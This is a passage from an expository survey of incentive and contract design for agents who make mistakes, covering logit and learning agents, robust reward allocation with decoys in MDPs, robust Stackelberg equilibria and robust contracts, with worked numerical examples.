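| Miscalculation he foresees | −0.54 | 1.21 | 9.9 |
| Miscalculation he doesn't foresee | 0 | a token amount | about 10.2 |
| Cost of attention | −0.76 | 1.46 | 9.9 |
| Genuine tastes | 0.63 | 0 | 10.2 |

All four agents behave the same way once they have signed, so the designer can't tell them apart by watching them work. She may learn more from seeing which agents turn the job down.

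She should tie any compensation to success, except for the token amount, which is better as a flat fee. Paying the foresighted miscalculator 1.21 on success raises his chance of working from 27% to 32%. A flat payment of 0.54 would compensate him just as well, but it wouldn't change how often he works, and she would earn only 9.6.

The calculation so far assumes that the agent chooses noisily whether to work but exactly whether to sign. Leaving can instead be modeled as a third action, worth zero to both sides, with the agent choosing among all three by the logit formula. At λ = 0.5 and no payment, he then leaves 42% of the time, and the designer's profit falls to 5.9. Her best payment is about 5.8, which reduces his chance of leaving to 13% and raises her profit to 7.6. Almost any payment now benefits her because it makes him less likely to leave, so her earlier decision to withdraw incentives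 depended on the assumption that he couldn't.

It also depended on limited liability. If the designer can fine the agent for failure, she can sell him the project for about 13.7 up front and let him keep the full 20 if it succeeds. Working is then better for him by 6, so even an agent with λ = 0.5 works 95% of the time. He breaks even on average, counting his mistakes, and the designer earns 13.7, close to the 14 that the project is worth when he always works. Higher stakes are therefore effective at reducing this kind of mistake, though few workers could afford such a contract and fewer would want the risk.

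### Basov's model of a learning agent

The logit agent makes a new noisy choice each time and doesn't learn from the result. Basov (2003), in *Incentives for Boundedly Rational Agents*, instead models how an agent finds a good action. His agent follows gradient dynamics, changing his behaviour in whatever direction improves his payoff and moving faster where the improvement is steeper. He also experiments at random and imitates other people. In a 2001 working paper, Basov calls this social learning "imitation of scope".

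Basov predicts that incentives will be weaker than the standard theory recommends. Slow adjustment can have this effect, as a simplified example that is not his own model shows. Suppose an agent produces output equal to his effort e, at a cost to him of e²/2, and the designer pays him a share β of the output. His pay also fluctuates with luck, and bearing that risk costs him ρβ²/2. The designer can adjust his fixed salary until he is just willing to take the job, so she wants the share that maximizes total surplus.

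A perfect chooser sets his effort equal to β, and the best share is 1/(1 + ρ). An agent who is still climbing towards his best effort may have reached only a fraction k of it. The surplus is then kβ − k²β²/2 − ρβ²/2, and the best share becomes

β = k / (k² + ρ).

When ρ = 1, the best share of output is 0.5 for a perfect chooser and 0.4 for an agent who gets only halfway to his optimal effort. The designer weakens the incentive because it produces less effort for the same risk. When ρ = 0.25, the share instead rises from 0.8 to 1. Risk now costs the designer little, so she makes up for the agent's slowness by paying him more for each unit of output.

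The designer has the same two reasons to change the payment as she did with the logit agent. Because the agent is less sensitive to incentives, she needs stronger ones to influence him, but she also gains less from strengthening them. Stronger incentives raise the wage bill in the logit example, whereas in this illustration they put more risk on the agent. Basov's prediction matches the cases where the second reason outweighs the first. The table shows that it need not do so at moderate levels of noise.

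Basov also finds a departure from the standard sufficient-statistic result, which economists associate with Bengt Holmström's 1979 work. Under that result, if the designer has a sufficient statistic for effort, meaning a measure that captures all the information about effort in the available data, she should base pay on it alone. For example, if sales figures already capture everything that can be known about how hard a salesman worked, also tying his bonus to a coin toss only exposes him to risk.

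Logit noise alone doesn't overturn this result. Suppose the agent's satisfaction with a payment is its square root, and the designer pays 16 or 0 after a success, depending on a coin toss. His satisfaction then averages 2, and her payment averages 8. A certain payment of 4 would give him the same satisfaction at half the cost. Because the coin toss is independent of effort, the switch doesn't change the expected value of working or shirking. A logit agent responds only to those values, so he works as often as before. The same argument holds for any choice rule that depends only on the expected value of each action.

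The result can fail only if something else about the contract affects what the agent does. For example, he might exaggerate small probabilities. If he treats a 10% chance as 20%, a one-in-ten chance of winning 10 motivates him like a payment of 2 but costs the designer only 1 on average, so his contract should include a lottery. The result might also fail if the agent learns by trial and error. If he judges each change of effort by his next pay packet, a formula with several measures may make it hard for him to see what the change did. The designer might then do better with one simple measure, even if a second would give her more information about his effort.

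Adjustment and noise sometimes lead to the same predictions. If an agent adjusts his action at a speed proportional to the slope of his expected payoff, and random experiments of constant size push it up and down, his behaviour settles into the logit distribution. But this is a special case. The main result of *Bounded rationality* (Basov, 2005) is that adjustment processes generically (that is, except in special cases) fail to support the restrictions that static models usually place on choice. The sufficient-statistic argument still holds in the logit case, so Basov's departure from it has to come from another part of the adjustment process, perhaps imitation.

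The principle that pay should depend only on informative measures can also hold in some form when agents misunderstand how effort leads to output. Schumacher and Thysen (2022) derive a behavioural version of it for agents whose beliefs about that link come from a misspecified model.

### Which conclusions depend on the kind of error?

The laboratory study *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships* found that logit predicted what people did much better than the standard theory, although logit could not explain the contracts people offered. Logit is therefore a reasonable starting point, but some of the numbers in the table depend on its exact shape.

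When the shocks are uniform with width 1, the agent is as sensitive near indifference as a logit agent with λ = 2. The designer's best offer to him is 7.5, which stops his shirking completely and earns her 10. She would offer the logit agent only 6.6 and accept that he shirks 21% of the time, because preventing the remaining mistakes would cost her more than she would gain.

The withdrawal of incentives doesn't depend on that choice of shocks. With uniform shocks, the best payment is 5 at width 2 and zero at width 4, the same as for logit agents of matching sensitivity. But it falls gradually from 5 to zero as the width grows from 2 to 3.3, whereas under logit it drops all at once.

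An agent with a fixed bias can also be too expensive to motivate. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* requires the intended action to be best according to the agent's own beliefs, so the designer has to pay a pessimist more. The worker who puts his chance of success with effort at 0.7 instead of 0.8 needs 6.67, which leaves her with 10.7. If he puts it at only 0.55, he needs 13.33, which would leave her with 5.3, so she does better to pay nothing and earn 8. But a pessimist never works by accident, so she gets none of the free effort that a noisy agent provides. An optimist can provide free effort, because if he believes that effort raises the chance of success to 0.9, he will work for 4, and she earns 12.8.

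Some agents fail to consider an action at all. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) shows that the designer may then prefer an incomplete contract, which leaves the agent unaware of some of his options, and that her choice depends on what he does by default. In the work-or-shirk example, if the agent works out of habit and has never thought of shirking, a payment of 2.5 covers his cost and the designer earns 14. If the contract mentioned shirking, even to forbid it, she would have to pay 5 and would earn 12. If he instead shirks out of habit and has never thought of working, she gains by telling him that he could work, because a payment of 5 raises her profit from 8 to 12. She earns more by offering weaker incentives to the habitual worker, as she does with the very noisy agent. But the habitual worker keeps working only as long as he doesn't think of shirking, whereas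 the noisy agent already knows his options and will go on making mistakes.

All of these calculations treat the agent's errors as fixed while the designer varies the payment. Basov (2013) drops that assumption in *Emotional Temperature, Probabilistic Choice and the Optimal Power of Incentives*. In his account, emotions make it harder to judge the consequences of a choice, but they also let people feel the difference between good and bad outcomes. Some emotion is therefore useful, even though it leaves a permanent chance of error. He assumes powerful incentives raise the agent's emotional temperature, so the contract changes both how rational the agent is and what the agent is paid for.

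The best payment can change substantially when the agent's precision depends on the payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that precision falls as the payment rises, according to λ = 10/t, so that λ = 2 at a payment of 5. If precision stayed at 2, the designer would offer 6.6 and earn 9.6. Because a larger payment makes the agent more erratic, she offers only about 6.1 and earns 9.3. At a payment of 7.5, he works 79% of the time, compared with 88% if his precision had stayed at 2. No payment would get him to work more than about 98% of the time.

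## How can a reward function be protected against an agent's small mistakes?

An agent who makes a long sequence of choices can go wrong at every step, and the designer may be able to influence him in only a few places. Wu and colleagues study this problem using the example of a network defender who plants decoy machines to attract an intruder. The designer places her limited bonuses before the agent plans his route, and she wants to change what he does. By contrast, engineers use potential-based shaping to help a program learn faster without changing its best policy.

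In one example, an intruder moves around a 4×4 grid that contains a true goal, worth 1 to him, and a decoy. Path 1 leads to the decoy and Path 2 to the true goal. A defender earns 1 if he takes Path 1 and nothing if he takes Path 2. If she makes the decoy worth x to him, he prefers Path 1 when x is above 1 and Path 2 when it is below. With a budget of exactly 1, she can raise x only to 1, which leaves him indifferent. The same allocation then earns her either 1 or 0, depending on how he breaks the tie.

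The designer could assume that an agent who is indifferent between plans will choose the one that is worst for her. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) makes this assumption when looking for the cheapest incentives that bring an agent to a target with the highest possible probability. If any of the plans that are best for the agent falls short of that probability, he follows that plan. If they all achieve it, he follows the one that costs the designer most.

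With a slightly larger budget, an offer of 1.0001 would be enough for a designer who worries only about ties. But an intruder who undervalues the decoy by 0.0002 would still go to the true goal. Wu and colleagues look for a design that still works despite such misjudgments and some random error.

### Measuring how much room a design leaves

A plan's allocation region is the set of allocations that make that plan a best response for the agent. In the grid, the region for Path 1 contains every x of at least 1 and the region for Path 2 contains every x of at most 1, so they meet at the tie, x = 1.

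With several decoys, an allocation is a list of rewards, one for each. The agent's payoff from a plan is then

(reward from everything else) + Σᵢ xᵢmᵢ,

where xᵢ is the reward at decoy i and mᵢ is the expected number of times the plan takes him there, with later visits discounted. For a fixed plan, this payoff changes in a straight line as the designer changes any xᵢ. Each region therefore has flat sides and no dents: if a plan is best under two allocations, it is also best under every allocation on the line between them.

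An allocation x is an interior point of the region for plan m if, for some c > 0, m remains a best response after any change to x whose absolute amounts add up to at most c. The largest such c is the margin. The allocation is an optimal interior point if m also gives the designer v*, the highest payoff she can get from an agent who chooses perfectly and breaks ties in her favour.

In the grid, x = 1 has a margin of zero and x = 1.5 has a margin of 0.5. The designer gains nothing by saving her budget, so with a budget of 4 she would put it all on the decoy and get a margin of 3.

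Errors at different decoys add up. A margin of 0.5 protects against an intruder who misjudges one decoy by 0.4, or two decoys by 0.2 each. If he misjudges both by 0.3, the total error is 0.6 and the guarantee no longer applies, although he may still do what she wants.

### Why the margin works

Suppose plan m has a margin of c, so it stays a best response when the reward at any one decoy is raised or lowered by c. Any plan that the agent finds just as good as m must then visit every decoy as often as m does. If it visited some decoy more often, raising the reward there by c would make it strictly better than m, and if it visited that decoy less often, lowering the reward by c would do so.

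The agent may be indifferent between two plans, such as two routes to the same decoy. Such a tie can't hurt the defender, because her payoff counts only visits to decoys and is the same under either plan.

The argument about ties also covers misjudged rewards. If the agent's errors about the decoys' rewards total e, which is less than c, the allocation he sees is still inside the region, with a margin of at least c − e. The designer therefore still gets v*.

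The margin also limits how attractive a wrong plan can be. If such a plan visits some decoy less often than m by q, then by the same comparison the agent loses at least cq in reward by following it. In the grid with 4 on the decoy, he loses 3 by going to the true goal, which is exactly the margin. If a noisy agent chose between the two paths by the logit formula with τ = 0.1, he would take Path 1 half the time at x = 1, 73% of the time at x = 1.1 and 99.3% of the time at x = 1.5.

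### When can she afford a margin?

Wu and colleagues prove that an optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when the designer can get v* without spending her whole budget. She can divide any leftover budget equally among the decoys, and every plan then gains in proportion to its visits to decoys. The plan she wants makes the most visits, so it gains the most, which breaks its tie with any plan that is worse for her. Any remaining ties are between plans she values equally, and a small further adjustment moves the allocation into the interior of the region for one of them.

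Conversely, if an interior point exists, the designer doesn't need the whole budget, because from that point she can always take a little reward off a decoy without changing the agent's plan.

The grid with a budget of 1 fails this condition because the designer needs the whole budget to create the tie. A budget of 1.2 would allow a margin of 0.2. Wu and colleagues call their conditions for existence mild, which seems fair when the designer has budget to spare. The conditions are less likely to hold if she chose an ambitious target because it was just within her budget.

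She could also settle for a slightly less valuable plan. The arguments about ties and misjudged rewards don't depend on m being her favourite plan, so if another plan would earn her 0.95 of v* and leave a comfortable margin, they would guarantee her that amount. The paper's method excludes this trade because it accepts only allocations that earn the full v* from a perfect chooser.

An allocation with a zero margin can still be safe. Suppose the true goal is worth 1, the budget is 4, and the intruder has three other routes: one to decoy A, one to decoy B, and a slippery one that ends at either with equal probability. If the designer puts 2 on each decoy, all three routes are equally good for him, and she earns 1 whichever he takes. The margin is still zero, because raising the reward at one decoy makes him prefer the direct route to it. If she puts all 4 on decoy A, the margin is 3. Wu and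 colleagues prove that if any optimal allocation is safe against ties, some optimal allocation has a positive margin.

### Finding the design with the largest margin

The designer could in principle work out the region for every plan and pick the allocation with the largest margin for error. She can ignore plans in which the agent randomises, because a mixture of plans is a best response only when each plan in it is also a best response.

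That still leaves too many plans to list. An agent with four actions in each of the 16 cells of a 4×4 grid has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, deterministic plans. On a 6×6 grid, there are about 5 × 10²¹.

Wu and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They first solve the ordinary reward-design problem to find v*. They then search for an allocation x, a plan m and a number c, making c as large as possible under three conditions:

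- x stays within the budget.
- m gives the designer v*.
- m is a best response after the reward at any single decoy goes up or down by c.

The last condition is enough because the regions are convex. The changes that total at most c form a diamond-shaped solid, and each of its corners is a change of c to a single decoy. If m is best at every corner, it is also best everywhere inside. With three decoys, the program therefore has to check only six altered reward functions instead of infinitely many.

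For each altered reward function, the program must also require m to be a best response. It calculates how much each state is worth to the agent and requires that, for each action in each state, either m never takes that action or the action is as good as any other available there. The program needs whole-number variables because a variable that can only be 0 or 1 records which of these two conditions holds. Standard commercial software can solve the program, and Wu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

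Larger problems may be much harder. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the budgeted problem they study is NP-hard even when the agent never errs, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. They offer fast approximation algorithms for stochastic trees and for processes with deterministic moves and a finite horizon. A grid where the intruder can slip sideways and walk in circles belongs to neither class.

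### What if the agent errs at random?

The margin protects the designer completely against an agent who misjudges the decoys slightly and then plans perfectly. The designer needs a different guarantee against an agent who makes random errors. Wu and colleagues model such an agent as an entropy-regularised planner, who maximises his expected discounted reward plus τ times the discounted entropy of his choices. In each state he then follows the logit formula, with payoffs that account for the noise in his own later choices.

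If the allocation is an optimal interior point, the designer earns at least

(1 − 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ))) × v*.

Here τ is the amount of noise, |A| is the number of actions available in each state, and log is the natural logarithm. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it arrives one step later, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. The gap b is the difference between the agent's payoff from a plan that is optimal for him and his payoff from the best deterministic plan that isn't.

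This form arises because the agent gives up reward only to gain entropy, which is at most log|A| per step. Over the whole sequence, he gives up at most τ log|A| / (1 − γ). His noisy behaviour is equivalent to a random mixture of deterministic plans, and each plan that isn't optimal for him yields at least b less reward than one that is. Such plans can therefore make up at most τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ)) of the mixture. The rest are best responses, and the argument about ties shows that each of them gives the designer v*.

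For an agent who maximises exactly this sum, the argument gives a loss half as large as the one in the published bound, so the published bound is somewhat cautious. The table uses 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5.

| Noise τ | Share of v* guaranteed by the published bound | Share guaranteed by the argument above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94% | 97% |
| 0.005 | 72% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 72% |
| 0.018 | about 0 | 50% |

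Once τ reaches about 0.018, the published bound guarantees nothing. To keep a 90% guarantee at τ = 0.01, the designer would need a b of about 2.8, nearly three times what a true goal is worth to the intruder.

The designer often cannot achieve a gap that large, because b depends on the mistake that loses the agent the least reward anywhere in the problem. Suppose he reaches some state only 1% of the time, and the wrong action there loses him 0.1 in reward. A plan that differs from his best one only in that state loses him 0.001 on average, so b is at most 0.001. With the same γ and number of actions, the bound then guarantees nothing once τ passes 0.00004. Yet the designer would hardly notice the mistake, since it can affect at most 1% of visits. In a problem with many states, she is likely to do much better than the bound guarantees.

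Wu and colleagues prove similar results for another form of entropy regularisation and for agents who make δ-optimal responses.

### Testing the design on simulated intruders

Wu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In each, they compared the allocation with the largest margin to whichever optimal allocation the solver returned for the ordinary problem. The two allocations are worth the same against a perfect chooser who breaks ties in the defender's favour, so any difference between them comes from the intruder's mistakes or from how he breaks ties.

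In the 6×6 grid, the intruder moves in the direction he wants with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. There are two true goals, each worth 1 to him, and two decoys. The defender can divide a budget of 4 between the decoys. The nearest true goal is three moves from the intruder's start, and the nearest decoy is five. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and no slipping, that decoy would need a reward of about 1.23 to match the nearest true goal. The 10×10 grid follows the same rules with three true goals and three decoys, and the nearest decoy is seven moves away.

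The third environment is an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder can take through a network. Each of the intruder's four actions can lead to any of several nodes. From the start, for example, one action leads to node 1 with probability 0.7 and to each of three other nodes with probability 0.1. The graph contains one true goal and two decoys, and the budget is again 4.

One test examined what happens when the intruder breaks ties against the defender. Rounding in the solver can make an exact tie disappear, so the intruder chose, from all the plans with payoffs within a small distance ε of his best, the one that was worst for the defender. The test was repeated for several values of ε. Each allocation was also tested against entropy-regularised intruders with different amounts of noise.

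Wu and colleagues conclude from the experiments that their design is more robust than the standard approach and doesn't take much more computing. However, an arbitrary allocation is a weak baseline, because the solver doesn't select it to avoid ties.

A designer who knows τ and plans for it would be a stronger opponent, and the theory doesn't rule out that she would do much better when the intruder is very noisy. At τ = 0.1, with four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees nothing unless b exceeds about 2.8.

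The entropy term suggests how the design with the largest margin could do worse than another. At τ = 0.1, random movement is worth up to 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14 per step to the intruder, or 1.39 in total if γ = 0.9 and he wanders forever. A reward of 2 that is seven moves away is worth only 0.96 to him after discounting, so he may have little interest in reaching it. A reward of 4 at the same distance is worth 1.91. A designer who knows the intruder is this noisy might therefore put her whole budget on one accessible decoy, even if another allocation has a larger margin.

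Taken literally, this intruder prefers wandering to reaching a goal, which real intruders may not. But the calculation also suggests that the margin may be a poor guide to a planner who is far from perfect, because it measures how far the rewards can change before a perfect planner changes his mind. A designer with even a rough estimate of τ should test the robust design at that value before using it.

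### When the designer cares about the route

In these examples, the defender's goal is exactly what she rewards, because she scores 1 when the intruder reaches a decoy. Wu and colleagues show that the protection can disappear when the designer's goal differs from what she rewards.

One example is another 4×4 grid. The agent has no goals of his own, and the designer earns 1 if he passes through cell (3, 3). She has a budget of 1 and can place a reward only at cell (4, 2). Two paths lead to that reward, and only Path 1 passes through (3, 3). There is no discounting, so any positive reward makes both paths equally good for the agent. A reward of 0.5 is well inside the range that makes Path 1 optimal, but the designer still earns either 1 or 0, depending on how the agent breaks the tie.

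Both paths collect the same reward, so changing its size can't make one more rewarding than the other. By the argument about ties, the two paths still visit (4, 2) equally often, but the designer can no longer infer anything about her payoff from this.

The designer can define the margin over the agent's entire reward function. Wu and colleagues call a reward function an interior point if the plan stays best after any small change to any of the rewards, including those the designer can't control. An interior point has exactly one best plan. Any two plans differ in how often they take some action in some state, so if another plan were tied for best, slightly raising or lowering the reward for that action would make the other plan better. The designer is therefore protected whatever she cares about, and the margin accounts for errors about the true goals as well as the decoys. The bound for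 noisy agents also keeps the same form, provided that her rewards are never negative.

This stronger margin is harder to get. The 4×4 grid has 64 combinations of state and action, but the designer in the example can change the reward in only one cell, and no change there will make the agent prefer Path 1. Even harmless ties are now a problem. On a grid without slipping, an agent who has to move two cells right and two cells up can do so in six equally short ways, so he has no unique best plan unless some reward distinguishes them. Wu and colleagues say their budget condition doesn't carry over to this case.

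The designer would do better if she could pay for more things. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, she can attach a side payment to any action in any state and offer different payments to agents who differ in their rewards, discount factors and transition probabilities. With such payments, a small bonus for the move into (3, 3) would be enough to break the tie in the example.

The designer could also make payments depend on what the agent has done so far. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) studies a designer who commits to reduce later payments if the agent leaves certain trajectories. It also extends a known result from single choices to MDPs, showing that a designer can convert a contract that the agent has almost no reason to disobey into one that he has no reason to disobey. In the grid, a reward that the agent loses if he skips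 (3, 3) would separate the two paths even if the designer could pay only at (4, 2).

### Later work

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper by Wu and colleagues in 2025, and some of its authors have since worked on designers who know less about the agent. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the incentives to an agent whose rewards the designer doesn't know. *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses incentives to find out which of several possible types of agent the designer faces. The types can differ in their rewards, in how their actions affect the state, or both. A designer who learns more about the agent needs less margin to cover what she doesn't know.

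Hu and Tao (2026), in *Optimal Robust Subsidy Policies for Irrational Agent in Principal-Agent MDPs*, study a designer who offers subsidies to an agent who makes small mistakes. The agent may follow any policy whose total expected payoff is within ε of his best, and the designer wants the highest return she can guarantee whichever of these policies he follows. Hu and Tao prove that her problem reduces to maximising a concave function of a single number, so the best value is easy to find even though the agent has a huge number of policies to choose from. The best subsidies are concentrated along the trajectories that maximise the combined payoff of the designer and the agent.

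The result depends on limiting the agent's total loss. An agent who can lose up to 0.1 at every step can lose 1 in total when γ = 0.9, but he can't lose it all in a single mistake. Hu and Tao try two natural ways of limiting his loss state by state instead, and the problem becomes intractable under both. One makes the agent's choices depend on his history as well as his current state, and the other makes finding the best subsidies NP-hard.

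## What can be guaranteed when only the size of the agent's mistakes is known?

Hu and Tao's worst-case approach also works when the agent makes a single choice. The designer assumes that he may take any δ-optimal action, meaning one that gives him less than δ below his best possible payoff, and judges each design by whichever of those actions is worst for her.

In the work-or-shirk example, let δ = 0.5. At a payment of 5 the agent may shirk, so the designer can count on only 6. To rule out shirking, she has to make it cost him 0.5:

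0.4t − 2 = 0.5, so t = 6.25.

Her profit is then 0.8 × (20 − 6.25) = 11. The protection costs her 1, since she would earn 12 from a perfect chooser.

For other values of δ, she pays 5 + 2.5δ and earns 12 − 2δ. When δ is above 2, she does better to pay nothing, because she earns 8 even if the agent always shirks.

### The robust Stackelberg equilibrium

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies this approach in finite games where the designer commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, and the agent responds. A robust Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the designer's strategy with the best worst case and the agent's response that produces that worst case.

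Whether the designer has a best payment depends on whether the inequality in the definition is strict. At a payment of 6.25, shirking leaves the agent exactly δ = 0.5 worse off than working. Gan and colleagues count an action as possible only if the agent would lose strictly less than δ by taking it, so he works. If they also counted actions that lose him exactly δ, the designer would have to pay more than 6.25 and would have no best payment, the same problem that pessimistic tie-breaking causes.

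With the strict inequality, a solution exists in every finite game for every positive δ, because the designer's worst case can't suddenly get worse when she reaches a strategy she has been gradually approaching. Any action the agent might take at that strategy was already possible just before she reached it.

Gan and colleagues use the inducibility gap Δ to describe how much the designer loses by planning for mistakes. Δ is the largest number such that, for every action of the agent, the designer has some strategy that makes this action better for him than any other by at least Δ. The following game, adapted from one of their examples, has two actions, A and B.

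| Designer's strategy | Agent's payoff from A | Agent's payoff from B | Designer's payoff from A | Designer's payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strategy 3 makes A better by 1, and strategy 2 makes B better by 1, so Δ = 1. Against a perfect chooser who breaks ties in her favour, the designer plays strategy 1 and earns 1. If δ = 0.2, she can instead play strategy 1 with probability 0.8 and strategy 3 with probability 0.2. The agent then expects 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B, a gap of 0.2 that is just enough to rule out B, and the designer earns 0.8.

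The general proof uses the same mixture. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than Δ. The designer plays her optimistic strategy with probability 1 − δ/Δ, and with probability δ/Δ she plays the strategy that makes the wanted action better by Δ. The wanted action is at least as good as any other under the optimistic strategy, so under the mixture it is better by at least

(1 − δ/Δ) × 0 + (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ.

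The agent therefore takes it, and the designer loses at most a fraction δ/Δ of her optimistic payoff. In the example she loses exactly that fraction, and no mixture would do better.

The designer can also use this result to allow for her own mistakes. If each of her estimates of the agent's payoffs is off by at most 0.01, an action that really loses him less than δ will seem to lose him less than δ + 0.02. She can plan for the larger number, and she loses little by doing so when δ is well below Δ.

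### When the guarantee fails

The bound no longer applies once δ reaches Δ, and the designer's guaranteed payoff can then drop suddenly. In an example by Gan and colleagues, she has five strategies, each meant to induce a different action. If the agent responds as intended, the strategies earn her 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and him 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 1. Any other response earns both of them nothing. Here Δ = 0.01. The designer can guarantee herself 1 as long as δ is at most 0.01, but only 0.8 if δ is slightly larger, and only 0.2 once it passes 0.04.

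The assumption that Δ is positive also matters more when the agent chooses imperfectly. Suppose an action C always gives the agent a payoff 0.05 lower than A does. A perfect chooser never takes C, so the designer can delete it from the problem. But an agent with δ = 0.1 may take C whenever A is his best action, and the designer has no strategy that prevents this. If C is very bad for her, she may have to give up on making A his best action.

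She can't avoid these difficulties by being as cautious as possible. A maximin strategy maximises her worst-case payoff if the agent may take any action, however bad for him. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the robust strategy guarantees her at least 0.25 more than either the maximin or the optimistic strategy.

Finding the robust strategy can also be hard. The designer has to keep track of the set of actions that the agent might take, and n actions can form 2ⁿ sets. The paper's exact method solves a separate linear program for each combination of a set, the action in it that is best for the agent, and the action in it that is worst for the designer. That makes 28,160 programs for 10 actions and about 250 billion for 30.

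Gan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even if the designer will accept a strategy within 1/(2n) of the best. A fast method would also solve the well-known puzzle of deciding whether, given a list of triples drawn from 3k items, k of the triples can cover every item exactly once. In their game, each triple is a strategy for the designer. For every item, the agent has an action that earns the designer nothing, and she can rule it out only if the triples containing that item have a total probability close to 1/k. But if she plays any triple with a small but non-negligible probability, another harmful action becomes possible. She must therefore play each triple either heavily or hardly at all, which turns a choice of probabilities into a series of yes-or-no decisions.

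There is also an approximation method that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the size of the game. It lists all mixtures whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, for a suitable k, and searches near each one. This can still take very long. With 10 strategies, 10 actions and an allowed error of 0.1, k is 150 and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ mixtures, so the exact method would be much faster. When Δ is much larger than δ, the designer needs neither method, because the mixture in the proof is already close to the best.

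### Why contracts are easier

An employer can do something that the designer in these games can't: she can give the agent part of her own gain. Bacchiocchi and colleagues use this to prove that a robust contract earns at least

OPT − 2√δ + δ,

where OPT is her profit from the best contract for a perfect chooser, and rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1.

The argument starts with the best contract for a perfect chooser, under which the agent takes action a. The designer then adds to the agent's payment for each outcome a share s of the profit that contract would have left her. This moves every payment a fraction s of the way towards her own reward from that outcome.

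Suppose the agent responds to the new contract by taking another action b. Let G be the designer's profit from a minus the profit from b, both under the old contract. The agent liked a at least as much as b under the old contract, and the added share pays him sG more for a than for b, so b now gives him at least sG less than a. He takes only actions whose payoff is less than δ below the best he could get, so sG < δ, or G < δ/s.

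The designer keeps a fraction 1 − s of her old profit from b, so she earns at least

(1 − s)(OPT − δ/s).

Giving the agent a larger share s costs the principal more but makes the agent's mistakes less harmful. If she sets s = √δ, she earns at least (1 − √δ)(OPT − √δ), which is at least OPT − 2√δ + δ because OPT is at most 1.

In the work-or-shirk example, we divide all payoffs by 20 to put them on the scale the bound requires, so δ = 0.5 becomes 0.025. The bound then guarantees a profit of only 6.2 in the original units. The contract from the proof pays 7.37 on success and earns 10.1, and the best robust contract earns 11. The bound is weak here because the agent can make only one kind of mistake.

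The bound is exact in a simplified version of an example from the paper. Suppose success is worth 1 to the designer and the agent can choose any probability of success at no cost to himself. An agent who chose perfectly and broke ties in her favour would succeed every time without pay. If the designer pays α on success and the agent succeeds with probability R, he loses α(1 − R) compared with his best choice. This loss must be less than δ, so he may choose any R above 1 − δ/α. Her worst-case payoff is (1 − α)(1 − δ/α), which she maximizes by setting α = √δ. With δ = 0.01, she pays 0.1 on success, he may succeed only 90% of the time, and she earns 0.81, which equals the bound.

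This argument doesn't use the inducibility gap. In a Stackelberg game, whatever the designer does, some action may be terrible for her but almost harmless to the agent. Under a contract, an action can hurt her only by leading to worse outcomes, and she can make those outcomes worse for the agent too. Her guaranteed profit therefore changes continuously with δ, without the sudden drop seen in the game with five strategies.

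The protection still reduces the designer's profit. If the agent can quit at no cost and produce nothing, she has to make his best action worth at least δ to him, or he might quit. Her profit is therefore either zero or at most the largest possible surplus minus δ.

### Why a computer can find the best robust contract

Bacchiocchi and colleagues also show that a computer can find the best robust contract in polynomial time. The method guesses the agent's best action and, among the actions he might take instead, the one that is worst for the designer. With n actions, there are only n² such guesses. Every other action must then give the agent at least δ less than his best action, or be no worse for the designer than the guessed worst action.

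An either-or condition for each action could again produce 2ⁿ cases. But under any contract, the principal's and agent's payoffs from an action add up to its surplus, R − c, so each of the two alternatives sets an upper limit on the action's expected payment. The action satisfies at least one of them if its expected payment is below the higher limit.

Which limit is higher depends only on whether the action's surplus is above or below a threshold that is the same for all actions. The method sorts the actions by surplus and tries each of the n + 1 places where the threshold could fall. Each place gives one linear program, so there are n²(n + 1) in total. That is 1,100 for 10 actions and 27,900 for 30, compared with 250 billion for a Stackelberg game with 30 actions.

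### Learning a robust contract from outcomes

The designer needs to know the agent's costs and what each action leads to in order to do this calculation. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also consider a designer who knows neither. In each of T rounds, she deals with an agent whose type is drawn at random, and she sees only the outcome.

The algorithm lists contracts on an evenly spaced grid, with every payment between 0 and 1, and treats each contract as an arm of a slot machine. It then runs UCB1, a standard method that keeps trying whichever arm has the highest plausible average given the results so far. The grid needs to contain at least one nearly optimal contract, and the profit-sharing argument shows that it does. Rounding a contract to the grid slightly changes what the agent is willing to do, but if the designer first moves the payments a little towards her own rewards, the change can't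 lower her payoff by much.

The designer's average loss per round, compared with the best robust contract in this range, shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2(m+1))), where T is the number of rounds and m is the number of possible outcomes. Halving the bound on her loss takes 64 times as many rounds with two outcomes and 4,096 times as many with five. A lower bound by Zhu and colleagues (2023) shows that no algorithm can avoid slow learning when there are many outcomes. An employer who wants to learn this way should therefore sort results into a few broad categories.

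### When the designer can only offer information

In Bayesian persuasion, the designer influences the agent by choosing what to tell him. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) begins with a seller who knows whether an apple is good. The buyer thinks it is good with probability 1/3. He gains 1 from buying a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one, so without more information he won't buy.

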